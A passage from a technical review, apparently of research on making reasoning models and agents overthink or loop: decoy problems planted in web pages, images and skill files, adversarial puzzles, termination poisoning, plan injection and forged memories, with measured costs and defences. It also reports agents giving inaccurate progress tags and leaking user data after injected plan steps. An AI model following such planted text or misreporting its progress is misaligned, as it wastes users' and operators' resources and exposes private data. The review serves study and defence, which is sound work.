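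Results for later models are mixed. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models released in 2025 on missing-premise questions from Fan and colleagues' sets. OpenAI's o3 wrote 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as on the intact questions, depending on the set, and Qwen3-Thinking wrote 2.0 to 3.5 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 20% less on the two sets of school word problems, but 2.8 times as much on the competition problems. Wang and colleagues recorded only lengths, so Gemini's shorter responses could be quick refusals or quick wrong answers.

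### Searching for worse questions

An attacker can deliberately ask questions with false or missing premises. Many services charge a flat subscription, so the provider pays for any extra reasoning, and an attacker who finds a question that causes especially long reasoning can send it repeatedly.

Wang and colleagues automated the search with a genetic algorithm. It splits ordinary mathematics problems into premises and questions, then repeatedly mixes them across problems, alters them, and keeps the versions that draw the longest and most hesitant responses. The attacker only needs to send about 60 queries to each target model and read the replies. The targets were DeepSeek-R1 and the three later models.

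The headline result, a 26.1-fold increase in response length for DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems, compares the longest response to an attack (12,206 tokens) with the longest response to an unaltered problem (467 tokens). Average increases were smaller, ranging from 1.3-fold for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SVAMP to 24.8-fold for DeepSeek-R1 on the competition problems.

Even the average increase for DeepSeek-R1 depends on a surprisingly short baseline. Wang and colleagues report an average of 355 tokens on intact competition problems, whereas Fan and colleagues measured 3,200 on problems from the same benchmark. Against the longer baseline, the attack's average of 8,817 tokens would be only 2.8 times as long. The two teams may have used different samples or counted different parts of the output.

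Comparing the evolved questions with simple missing-premise questions avoids that problem. The evolved questions drew responses 1.3 to 2.7 times as long in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and 5.4 times as long in the twelfth. The search therefore lengthens responses further, but much of the increase comes from the flaw in the question itself. An attacker can also run the search on a small open model and send only the resulting questions to the target. SVAMP questions that Wang and colleagues evolved on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lengthened the four targets' average responses by 2.3 to 8.1 times.

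### From a false claim to a loop

*RECUR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from counterfactual questions, which contain a false claim about a problem the model can solve. For example, a question may present a wrong answer as correct, or the correct answer as wrong. The model solves the problem, finds that its result conflicts with the claim, and reconsiders, often reaching the correct answer several times in one chain.

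The attackers then turn this wavering into a loop, which requires an open model so that they can read its token probabilities and control which tokens it outputs. Finally, they condense the looping chain into a prompt of roughly 1,000 tokens. A model given its own earlier reasoning in a prompt tends to repeat it, and the same prompt also works on other models.

Wang and colleagues built these prompts from 20 GSM8K problems using three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the prompts lengthened those models' reasoning by 4.3 to 11.7 times on average. They then sent the prompts to DeepSeek-V3.2, o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 without access to the models' internals, and average increases ranged from 5.9 to 10.1 times. One Gemini response passed 64,000 tokens and came back without readable reasoning. On a server running the open models, about an eighth as many attack prompts as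 normal requests filled the memory, and the server processed about 90% fewer tokens per second.

The false claim accounts for only part of this. Without the steering stage, counterfactual questions lengthened reasoning by 2.6 to 3.0 times, close to the effect of a missing premise, but produced no loops in any of the three open models. Steering was also weaker without the false claim. It produced loops in 20%, 0% and 5% of attempts on the three models when it started from ordinary questions, compared with 55%, 20% and 25% when it started from counterfactual ones. The false claim seems to create uncertainty, which steering then turns into repetition.

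The main tests also used a temperature of zero, which favours loops. At a temperature of 1, the 14-billion-parameter model's average length fell from 6,089 tokens to 1,412, which is still 2.7 times its normal length at temperature zero.

### Puzzles that pass the filters

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that keep other models reasoning for as long as possible. The attacker needs open models and computing power for the training, but only ordinary user access to the target. The method estimates the response length from an open model's internal activations as that model reads the puzzle, which avoids waiting for a long response after every attempt.

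The examples used to start the training included contradictory constraints, but also nested logic puzzles and long verification tasks that may have valid answers. The results therefore don't separate the effect of flawed premises from the effect of well-posed problems that take a lot of work to solve.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Responses to puzzles of up to 256 tokens averaged 18,759 tokens, about seven times the average for two sets of ordinary questions and 1.6 times the average for AIME 2024 problems. Claude 4.5 averaged 24,701 tokens and GPT-5 averaged 6,783. They also report a ratio of 286.7, but this is output length divided by prompt length, not token amplification. Much of the effect did not depend on training the puzzle-writing model, since its puzzles drew an average of 12,201 tokens even before training.

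Liu and colleagues tested two filters with Qwen3-32B as the target. The input filter flagged a prompt if its wording was statistically unusual or if GPT-4o classified it as meant to provoke excessive reasoning. It caught every prompt from two older attacks, one using garbled text and the other very long prompts, but only 0.2% of the ReasoningBomb puzzles. The output filter used GPT-4o to check only the first 2,000 tokens of each response, since a filter that waited for the whole response could not prevent the excessive reasoning. It caught 1.3% of the puzzles, and the two filters together caught 1.6%. The output filter also flagged 1.1% of the responses to genuine AIME problems, so it barely distinguished attacks from legitimate hard problems.

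Capping response length limits the damage from an attack even when the attack isn't recognised. Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which one request in ten was an attack. With a cap of 32,000 tokens per response, the attacks took up 64.3% of the computing time and halved the number of ordinary requests served per minute. Lowering the cap to 4,000 tokens reduced the attacks' share of computing time to 27.4% and the drop in ordinary requests served to 28.5%, but a cap that low would also cut off many legitimate answers to hard questions.

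## Decoy problems planted in material the agent reads

A decoy problem is an irrelevant but laborious problem that someone plants in a web page, file or image. An agent that reads the material may spend thousands of tokens solving it. Decoys reach the model through other people's requests, whereas an attacker who uses a specially written question or puzzle has to send it to the model, and the provider can block an account that keeps doing so. Unlike an unanswerable question, a decoy usually has an answer that the model can reach with enough routine work.

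An attacker could add a Sudoku to an encyclopedia page about an architect, along with a sentence that gives the model a reason to solve it. When a user asks only what year the architect died, the model opens the page, works through the Sudoku in its chain of thought, finds the year and answers correctly. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, February 2025) introduced this kind of attack, and its 2026 revision adds tests on coding agents and newer models.

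### What the attacker maximises

Let $q$ be the user's question, $z$ the original page and $\tilde z$ an altered version. $R_\theta(q,\tilde z)$ is the number of reasoning tokens that the model $\theta$ writes when it reads the altered page, and $y$ and $\tilde y$ are its answers with the original and the altered page. The attacker looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_{\tilde z}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(q,\tilde z)\;\middle|\;\tilde y \approx y\right].$$

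This is the version of the page that produces the most reasoning on average without substantially changing the answer or making it mention the decoy. The formula uses an average because the length of a model's reasoning varies between runs.

The attack is hard for users to notice because the answer must stay correct. OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the raw reasoning tokens, and users on a flat subscription do not see the cost either. A wrong answer or a stray Sudoku might lead to a complaint, but a correct answer after a longer wait probably won't. The company that runs the application can see that the token count has risen, but it can't always see the reasoning that explains the increase.

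### Long problems are not always hard ones

Before choosing a decoy, Kumar and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used on different types of problem. A simple Sudoku took 21,080 tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. The difference was largest for o1-mini (25,561 and 7,916) and smallest for DeepSeek-R1 (17,092 and 12,595).

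They hypothesize that a model reasons longest when it can check its own steps. Each number in a Sudoku either fits or conflicts with another, so the model keeps finding mistakes and backtracking. In an olympiad problem, it often can't tell whether a step is right, so it finds less to correct. An operator therefore can't identify content that triggers long reasoning by looking for what people find difficult.

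For most tests, the researchers used a calculation on a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of states and rewards. These problems averaged 14,932 tokens and, like a Sudoku, consist of many small steps that the reasoning model can check.

Adding more work does not always lengthen the reasoning. When one decoy required the same calculation by several methods, a model wrote that the full working would be too long, assumed that the results agreed and moved on. The model also needs a plausible reason to do the work. In one failed case, it described the request as a possible attempt to make it do something unusual and answered from the rest of the text. The successful decoys made a trivial detail of the answer depend on the result, so solving the problem seemed relevant but hardly changed what the user saw.

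This may explain why the ReasoningBomb puzzles, which lengthened responses about sevenfold when sent as questions, had little effect in Kumar and colleagues' comparison. The puzzles raised o1's reasoning from 920 tokens to about 1,100, while OverThink raised it to 13,500.

### Measured increases

The largest test used a general decoy, a single text that an attacker can add to any page, on nine models and three question sets. FreshQA pairs factual questions with long Wikipedia articles, while SQuAD uses short Wikipedia passages. MuSR has three tasks based on invented stories: solving murder mysteries, working out where characters would look for objects, and assigning people to teams. The largest increases in reasoning tokens were 13× on FreshQA, 46× on SQuAD and 12× on MuSR.

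The results for o1 show why these figures differ so much:

| Questions | Reasoning tokens, clean text | Reasoning tokens, with decoy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× |

With the decoy, o1 used between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens on every set because it was solving the same problem each time. The 46× figure is high because o1 normally needs very little reasoning to answer a question about a short passage. The number of added tokens is more useful than the ratio for estimating costs.

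Other models were less affected. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew by only 1.4 to 2 times on the MuSR tasks, and a Mistral reasoning model's grew by about 3 times on FreshQA.

The answers mostly stayed the same. Across nine models and five question sets, accuracy fell in 30 of the 45 comparisons, rose in 9 and did not change in 6. Many of the drops were small, and with only 50 questions per MuSR task, a difference of a few percentage points in one comparison means little. But accuracy on the murder mysteries fell for eight of the nine models, by as much as 14 points for Claude 3.7, so the decoy probably lowers accuracy somewhat on questions that require careful reading.

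An attacker who knows which page the agent will read can tailor a decoy to it. Kumar and colleagues also wrote decoys that fit the subject of a particular page and improved them with an automated search. On 50 FreshQA questions, these decoys increased GPT-5's reasoning 27.7-fold without changing its accuracy. They increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 23.3-fold, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. They were also easier to notice, because some answers from both models included material from the decoy.

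Attackers do not need access to the target model. Decoys optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself (10.5-fold). Decoys optimised on o1-mini increased o1's reasoning by much less, only 2.9-fold.

### Images and coding agents

Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant material to images, such as an abstract-art style or facts in Swahili, and then asked a simple question about the object pictured. Across 15 altered images, reasoning grew by a factor of 1.5 in Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 in GPT-5 and 2.7 in Kimi K2.6.

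They also planted decoys in the README files, program code and skill files that coding agents read. Skill files hold instructions for a particular kind of task. The abstract reports an increase of up to 17×, but the highest average in the detailed results is 12.7×, for the open-source agent OpenCode running Kimi K2.6 with a decoy in a skill file. Decoys in skill files produced increases of 4.3× in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8× in Claude Code. All three agents still wrote programs that passed every test.

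Counting only reasoning tokens understates the effect on Codex and Claude Code because these agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the decoy. With the skill-file decoy, Claude Code's non-reasoning output rose 4.2-fold, from 2,495 tokens to 10,545. Users can notice extra files in a project more easily than hidden reasoning, so the attack is easier to detect in coding agents than in a chatbot.

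Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. On FreshQA questions with the decoy, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 used 3,610, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. The pattern does not hold for every kind of question, since on SQuAD GPT-5 used fewer tokens than o3-mini (2,940 versus 4,900).

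### What an attacked page costs

Kumar and colleagues give GPT-5's price as $10 per million output tokens, which include reasoning tokens. On a clean FreshQA page, GPT-5 used about 560 reasoning tokens, which cost 560 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0056. With the general decoy, it used 3,610, which cost $0.0361. The attack adds about 3 cents per question.

If agents read the page while answering 100,000 questions, the reasoning costs $3,610 instead of $560. With the most effective page-specific decoy, the reasoning would take about 15,500 tokens per question and cost $15,500 in total. The whole bill grows by a smaller factor than the reasoning cost because it also includes about 7,500 input tokens per question, which are cheaper and which the model reads with or without the decoy.

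### Defences against OverThink

Kumar and colleagues tested three kinds of defence on MuSR questions. The first was guardrails (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard), which are programs that flag malicious prompts. The second was filtering, in which GPT-4o kept only the parts of the text that seemed relevant to the question. The third was paraphrasing, in which a model rewrote the text before the reasoning model read it.

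| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% |
| Any of the three guardrails | General | No reduction | No change |
| Filtering | General | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Page-specific | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Page-specific | 820 | 40% |

The guardrails flagged nothing. They look for garbled strings or content that breaks a policy, and a mathematics exercise contains neither.

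With the general decoy, filtering reduced accuracy to zero. The answers addressed only the decoy, so GPT-4o had probably kept the decoy problem and deleted the story. The decoy includes a claim that it must be solved before the question, which makes it look highly relevant. With the page-specific decoy, filtering removed the extra reasoning but also halved accuracy, because the attacker had tied the decoy to information that the model needed. (The paper's text gives 40% for this case, but its table gives 30%.) An attacker who fails to increase the cost of running the agent can therefore still make it less accurate.

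Paraphrasing worked best. It eliminated the increase from the general decoy and cut the increase from the page-specific one to 1.5×, with accuracy 10 to 20 points lower than on clean text. Kumar and colleagues describe the defences as largely ineffective, which seems too harsh for paraphrasing. However, paraphrasing requires another model to rewrite every page.

The accuracy figures are only a rough guide. They are all multiples of ten, which suggests a very small sample, and the decoy is unlikely to be the real cause of the rise from 60% to 100%. The researchers tested filtering and paraphrasing only on attacked pages, so any downside for ordinary users is unknown.

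Some interfaces let the caller choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Setting o1 to low effort halved the tokens it used under attack, from 10,180 at high effort to 4,940. But it normally used only 350 tokens at low effort, so the attack still increased its token use 14-fold.

Kumar and colleagues suggest two other defences but did not test them. One is a monitor that checks the chain of thought for work unrelated to the question. The other is a reasoning budget set from the user's question alone, before the model sees any outside text, so that whoever wrote a page cannot influence it.

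### OTora: sending the agent to the decoy

OverThink relies on the agent reading a page that already contains the decoy. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) adds a first stage that makes the agent fetch the decoy. The attacker places a short trigger in the agent's instructions or in something it reads, such as a product page or an email. The trigger leads the agent to open a website that the attacker controls and that contains the decoy.

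The attack has two stages because agents often shorten or summarise long pages, which can break up a long problem. A short trigger is more likely to stay intact, and the attacker can format the second page so that the agent reads all of it. That page also contains general instructions that encourage the agent to reason at length on later turns. These instructions stay in the agent's context, so one visit can slow down the rest of the run.

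Li and colleagues tested simulated agents that shop online, handle email or operate a computer. With Llama 3.1 70B, the shopping agent normally took 30 seconds per task. After it opened the attacker's page, it took 325 seconds and wrote 9.7 times as much reasoning, but still made the right purchase about as often. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the time rose from 18 to 170 seconds, and the agent wrote 5.1 times as much reasoning. The researchers counted only the reasoning visible in the agent's thoughts and actions, and most of the models they tested are old.

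Each setting had only 50 tasks. For Llama's shopping agent, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy ran from 86% to 99% without the attack and from 88% to 99.5% with it, so the test could have missed a drop of several percentage points.

An agent that behaves correctly also doesn't trigger the harness to stop the run. Li and colleagues note that safeguards usually respond to wrong actions, refusals or policy violations, none of which occur when an agent completes its task slowly. A hard limit on time or tokens would still apply.

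These slowdowns occur only if both stages work. The researchers had full access to Llama's parameters, so they could optimise the trigger precisely, and they estimate that the whole attack succeeded on 87% of shopping tasks. They estimate 48% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they could reach only through its interface. If reasoning grows 5.1-fold in 48% of runs and stays the same in the rest, the average increase is about 3-fold.

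OTora also takes many tokens to prepare. For one shopping task with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the search for a trigger used 7.3 million tokens, which cost about $10. The search for a decoy used nearly 20 million more, most of them in 900 trial runs that averaged 21,000 tokens each. Attackers would have to slow down well over a thousand runs before the victim's token use matched their own.

The attack therefore makes economic sense only if the attacker can reuse the trigger, and reuse makes it much less reliable. When Li and colleagues optimised a trigger for one shopping task and tried it on 50 others, the success rate fell from 48% to 19% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 87% to 31% for Llama. OverThink's general decoy works on many pages without changes, so it looks like the more practical threat.

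Li and colleagues tested two defences on the Llama shopping agent and, unlike Kumar and colleagues, measured their effect on clean tasks. The first defence scored each piece of fetched text for relevance and discarded anything below a threshold. A fairly strict threshold reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 48%, but accuracy on clean tasks fell from 95% to 64%. The strictest threshold reduced the success rate to 22% and accuracy to 41%.

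The second defence stopped a run if any turn used far more reasoning tokens than normal. With the limit at two standard deviations above the mean, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time, and the agent could finish only 84% of clean tasks. At one standard deviation, the attack succeeded 38% of the time, and the agent could finish 55% of clean tasks. The check runs on every turn, so a long but legitimate task has many chances to exceed the limit. The attack spreads its extra reasoning over several turns, and when the stricter limit failed to stop it, reasoning was still 8.5 times as long.

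### CatAttack: one irrelevant sentence

Irrelevant text can affect a model even if it contains no problem to solve. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) describe CatAttack, an attack that adds a single sentence to a mathematics problem. They mainly aimed to cause wrong answers, and longer reasoning was a second effect. They placed the sentences directly in the question, not in a page the model retrieved.

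To find the sentences with less computation, the researchers first attacked DeepSeek V3, which does not write a long chain of thought. Another model repeatedly revised the text around 1,618 problems that V3 could solve, and V3 then answered 574 of them incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 also answered 114 of those 574 incorrectly. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only about 60% kept their original meaning. From those, they chose three sentences that fit any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a particular number as the answer.

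Rajeev and colleagues added each of three sentences separately to 225 new problems and counted a failure if any of the three led DeepSeek-R1 to a wrong answer. By this measure, its error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. This threefold increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had three chances to make a mistake on each problem. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts without any added sentence would include at least one error about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³ ≈ 0.044).

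The results for individual sentences do not have this problem. The savings advice multiplied DeepSeek-R1's errors by 1.7, and the suggested number doubled them. The fact about cats had no effect, assuming the results are in the same order as the paper's list of sentences, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. Doubling an error rate of 1.5% adds only three or four wrong answers in 225 problems.

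The sentences also lengthened some responses. DeepSeek-R1's response more than doubled in length in 16.2% of cases, compared with 9.9% for o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. Rajeev and colleagues do not report how often this happens when a model answers the same unaltered problem again, so normal variation may account for part of the increase. They also did not test any defences.

The suggested number had the strongest effect. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 correctly calculated the length of a triangle's side as 61, using 2,346 tokens. With an added question about whether the answer might be around 175, the model wrote 16,420 tokens and ran into contradictions. It then reasoned that the problem implied a number near 175, and answered 175.

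## False sub-goals and false progress reports

A decoy problem makes an agent reason for longer but doesn't change its goal or its judgment of when it has finished. Planted text can change both. Suppose the town hall agent finds the year the architect died on a page that also contains a false claim that the research is only half done. If the agent accepts this claim, it will keep searching for information it already has. An attacker could also add a step to the agent's stored plan that the user never requested. The agent may carry out that step along with the others, serving the attacker as well as the user.

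### Termination poisoning

Xu and colleagues define termination poisoning as planting text that makes an agent judge a finished task unfinished. They measure the effect by step amplification. In their tests of LoopTrap, which automates the attack, they counted amplification of 2× or more as a success.

The attacker needs only as much access as someone who writes a web page or plug-in. They know what kind of task the agent does but cannot see its instructions or watch it run, so they have to prepare the text in advance. They only want to make the agent waste steps, and its final answer can stay correct.

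Xu and colleagues wrote ten texts, which work in four ways:

- Some move the target. They report a false degree of completion or keep adding stages, so the end stays out of reach.
- Some exploit deference or sunk cost. They claim the authority of the system or of experts, or suggest that stopping now would waste the work already done.
- Some add endless or circular sub-goals, such as a check on every check, or prerequisites that depend on one another.
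- Some praise or score continued work. They compliment the agent on its progress, or give it an invented mark that leaves room for improvement.

The researchers took these ideas from studies of human bias. Their step counts show that the texts can make a run longer, but not that a language model responds to them for the same reasons a person does.

Several of the texts contain commands that a filter for hidden instructions might catch, but a false completion figure contains no commands. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment manipulation" for content that steers an agent's decision without any explicit instruction.

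### A circular sub-goal in the six-step search

Suppose an attacker has edited the architect's page and the page of one of his buildings. The first four steps of the town hall search go as usual, and then the run changes:

5. The agent looks up "died" and finds the year. A planted note beside it claims that the year is reliable only if it agrees with the opening date of the architect's last building.
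6. Instead of finishing, the agent searches for that building.
7. It looks up the opening date, but the page gives it only as a number of years after the architect's death.
8. It returns to the architect's page to confirm the year of death, and reads the same note again.

Steps 6 to 8 can now repeat. Each is reasonable on its own, since a careful researcher would also check a date against a second source. The agent can escape the loop only by noticing that the two dates depend on each other, or by deciding that the year it already has is good enough.

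If the agent goes round the loop twice before answering, the run takes 5 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 12 steps, double the normal number. Five rounds would take 21 steps, or 3.5 times the normal number. In Xu and colleagues' tests, circular prerequisites were the least effective of the ten texts, with an average increase of 1.99×. The effect varied widely between models. Grok-4 took 3.62 times the normal number of steps, GLM-5 took the normal number, and Kimi K2 Thinking took slightly fewer (0.89×).

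### Measured increases in steps

For the main test, Xu and colleagues ran eight models in the same ReAct-style agent on 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require web browsing, file handling and other tools. Each model ran every combination of question and text five times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model.

The fixed texts increased the number of steps by 2.33× on average. Praise was the most effective single text, at 2.71×. The average increase by type ranged from 2.1× for endless or circular sub-goals to 2.5× for praise and scores, so the choice of model mattered much more than the type of text.

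| Model | Average of the ten fixed texts | Most effective fixed text | Adapted texts | Questions on which an adapted text doubled the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50× | 4.13× | 3.87× | 98.3% |
| Grok-4 | 3.36× | 4.37× | 4.07× | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | 4.57× | 3.73× | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | 2.45× | 4.22× | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | 2.74× | 2.49× | 81.7% |
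| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74× | 2.34× | 4.31× | 88.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73× | 2.80× | 3.34× | 86.7% |
| GLM-5 | 1.31× | 1.72× | 2.61× | 71.8% |

Xu and colleagues contradict themselves on which models are most and least vulnerable. In one passage, they name GPT-4o as the most vulnerable, at 3.06×, and Gemini 3 Pro as the least, at 1.72×. In their detailed results, GPT-4o-mini is the most vulnerable and GLM-5 the least. The detailed results are probably right, because the averages match the figures for the individual texts and a later passage agrees with them.

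LoopTrap produces the adapted texts in the last two columns. It first runs the target agent on four trivial questions, with and without planted text, to find which kinds of pressure prolong its runs. GPT-4o then writes several texts about the specific question and selects the most promising. If the text fails to double the number of steps, GPT-4o uses the record of the run to diagnose the failure and tries again. LoopTrap saves successful texts as templates for later questions.

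Adapted texts increased steps by 3.57× and tokens by 3.93× on average. The largest increase in steps was 25×, at which the six-step town hall search would take 150 steps. Over 20 episodes, LoopTrap doubled the steps at least once for 86.3% of the combinations of agent and question.

LoopTrap's 86.3% success rate allows up to three attempts in each episode, or 60 in all, and requires only one to succeed. It reached 79% within five episodes. Repetition alone does not explain the result, because randomly chosen texts reached only 56.6% over the same number of episodes. But an attacker who plants one page in advance gets one attempt at each visitor, so the rate does not mean that a planted page works 86.3% of the time. To refine the text as LoopTrap does, the attacker would also need their own copy of the agent to run it on and a good idea of what the user will ask.

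The benefit of adapting the text is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues compare the 3.57× average with 2.61× for the best fixed text for each model. In their first experiment, however, the best fixed text for each model averaged 3.14× and beat the adapted texts on four of the eight models. They do not explain why fixed texts did worse the second time. One of the fixed texts they print mentions the benchmark's internal label for the question instead of the question's subject, so an agent could easily dismiss it.

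The initial questions may not identify a model's weaknesses very well either. In the worked example, GPT-4o took eight steps instead of two to name the largest ocean when a planted text asked it to check its own checks. LoopTrap therefore rated recursive checking as GPT-4o's main weakness. But on the 60 real questions, the two texts with endless or circular sub-goals were the least effective of the ten against GPT-4o.

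### Longer runs that still end

Xu and colleagues describe the attack as trapping agents in "unbounded execution loops", but they count it as successful when it doubles the number of steps, and all three runs they describe in detail ended.

In the longest run, GPT-4o had to find which two capitals of the Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN are furthest apart. This normally took six steps. The adapted text divided the task into stages that included comparing every pair of capitals in several sources. The agent spent 17 steps searching and opening pages on six websites, looking for a table of distances that it never found. It then calculated the distances from coordinates, did one more search and answered after 24 steps. A run that had ignored a fixed text gave the same answer. The other two runs took ten steps each, instead of the usual four and five.

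Whether an agent can run indefinitely depends on the limits in its harness, and Hou and colleagues note that these may cover only part of a repeating path. Termination poisoning does the most damage in programs with that defect. If the limits work, the attack either lengthens the run or makes the harness cut it off before the agent gives the answer it already has.

The tools in these tests were also simulated. A program generated plausible results from the context of each task, which avoided broken pages, logins and rate limits. This may make the attack look more effective than it would be on the real web, where the agent might have found a table of distances on the second site and stopped. Simulated pages can stay relevant but useless for as long as the agent keeps opening them. The tests also assume that the agent reads the planted text, but a real attacker would first have to get the page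 into the agent's search results.

The simulated search results also make it hard to tell whether the attack changes the agent's answers. One of the three questions asked for a US nuclear test with the same yield as a catastrophe covered in a 2008 article. After reading a fixed text, GPT-4o identified the Tunguska explosion and answered "Bravo". After reading an adapted text, it identified a propane explosion in Toronto and answered "Hercules". The runs diverged at the first search, so the simulated results, rather than the planted text, may have caused the different answers. Xu and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

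### Why checkable tasks resist better

The planted texts had less effect when the agent could check its own answer. A text that claimed system authority increased steps by 3.58× on technology questions but only 1.68× on mathematics and logic. An agent that has done a calculation can repeat it, get the same number and conclude that nothing is missing. A historical question always has another source to consult, so a claim that the research is incomplete is never plainly false. History questions were the most vulnerable overall, and praise increased their steps by 3.71×.

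The pattern isn't consistent. Xu and colleagues count scientific research among the open-ended tasks, but praise increased steps on science questions by only 1.68×. Each category had just 8 to 10 questions, so one or two unusual questions could shift the category's average.

Agents also misjudge their progress when nobody is trying to mislead them. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested agents that help simulated customers with telephone and internet problems. Each message to the customer had to end with a tag saying whether the agent was still gathering information, about to act, partway through or finished. The researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system.

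GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag 87% to 89% of the time once the task was finished, but at most 11.5% of the time partway through. Three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra was right every time partway through but only 48.1% of the time after completion, if we ignore a formatting fault in all of its tags. When these three models gave a wrong tag after completion, it always named an earlier stage. They treated finished work as unfinished, which is the error that termination poisoning is meant to cause.

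Some of these errors are defensible. Many occurred when the agent had handed the customer over to a person, or before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved. An inaccurate tag also does not mean the agent would have kept working. But Wang and colleagues also found that the tags changed with the conditions for continuing, even when the task was at the same point. They conclude that the harness should not rely on a model's reports alone when deciding whether to continue. Nobody has yet tested whether models that are cautious about declaring completion are easier to poison, and Xu and colleagues tested none of these newer models.

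### A corrupted plan

False sub-goals can also derail an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a plausible intermediate result leads the agent to revise its understanding of the task. Each later action may look harmless, even if the actions together serve the attacker.

An attacker can mislead an agent by editing its plan directly, without using a web page. The harness stores the plan with the history and sends both back to the model at each step. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, point out that many agents keep this material on the user's device or with another company. A compromised browser extension or poorly secured storage could let an attacker change it. They cite a DeepSeek database that was open to anyone online and exposed chat records and access keys.

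Plan injection means adding steps to an agent's stored plan. In one set of tests, the attacker could write to the stored context but could not change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. This access is narrow, but the author of a web page would not normally have it.

The main target was Agent-E, a web agent in which a planner divides the task into steps and a second component carries them out in the browser. The planner reviews the plan after every step. Patlan and colleagues tried three levels of added step:

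1. A step with no connection to the task, such as sending the user's address to a website during a recipe search. Agent-E's planner usually rejected these.
2. A step related to the subject of the task, such as recommending a particular grocery app for the recipe's ingredients.
3. A chain of steps that leads from the user's goal to the attacker's. The recipe search might lead to a search for restaurants that serve the dish, then to a lookup of the user's address to find the nearest one, and then to sending that address to an outside site.

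With GPT-4o as the planner, related steps made Agent-E express a chosen opinion in 94.7% of runs and promote a product in 78.7%, but give a false answer to a factual question in only 18.7%. Unrelated steps succeeded in 70.7% of the opinion runs and none of the factual ones. As with termination poisoning, the attack succeeded least often where the agent could compare the claim with evidence.

For private data, the success rate was 0% with unrelated steps, 35.6% with related steps and 53.3% with chains. The last two rates are probably 16 and 24 successes out of 45 runs, so the advantage of chains over related steps is a difference of only about eight runs. However, chains also did better in a second test of 45 web tasks. Agent-E gave away private data in 20.6% of runs with related steps and 46% with chains. Browser-use, which has no separate planner, did so in 31% and 63%, and in 19% even with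 unrelated steps.

These rates may overstate what an attacker could achieve with a single edit made without seeing the agent's work. In the second test, a language model read the agent's record of its work so far and wrote each added step to fit it.

### Why a plausible step passes as the agent's own

Agent-E's planner has no memory of writing the plan, which it receives as text in its context with nothing to show who wrote each line. It can reject steps that don't fit the user's request, so unrelated steps fail. But real plans also need steps that the user never mentioned. For example, finding out when an architect died required a search on a surname with initials. The planner could not plan if it rejected every such step, so its main test is whether a step is relevant to the request, and the attacker writes the false step to pass that test.

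Patlan and colleagues support this explanation by measuring how close in meaning the added steps were to the user's task and to the attacker's goal. Chained steps were fairly close to both, while unrelated steps were far from the task. They plotted this for only about nine tasks, a fifth of those in the second test.

Mistakes in the plan also spread to its execution. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of systems with separate planners and executors, altering the planner's prompt made a GPT-based system carry out harmful tasks 84.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for altering the executor's prompt. With Gemini, both rates were about 85%.

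Forged records can also make an agent skip necessary work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attacker who writes false reasoning into an agent's long-term memory, so that the agent later treats a required check as already done. The forgery copies the format of the agent's own notes, which an attacker can learn from public documentation. Text placed directly in the chain of thought similarly exploits an agent's failure to distinguish its own writing from an attacker's.

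### An earlier attempt

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents loop before anyone had described termination poisoning. They used a much blunter method, ending the user's request in 144 simulated tasks with a direct order to repeat the previous action many times. The failure rate rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

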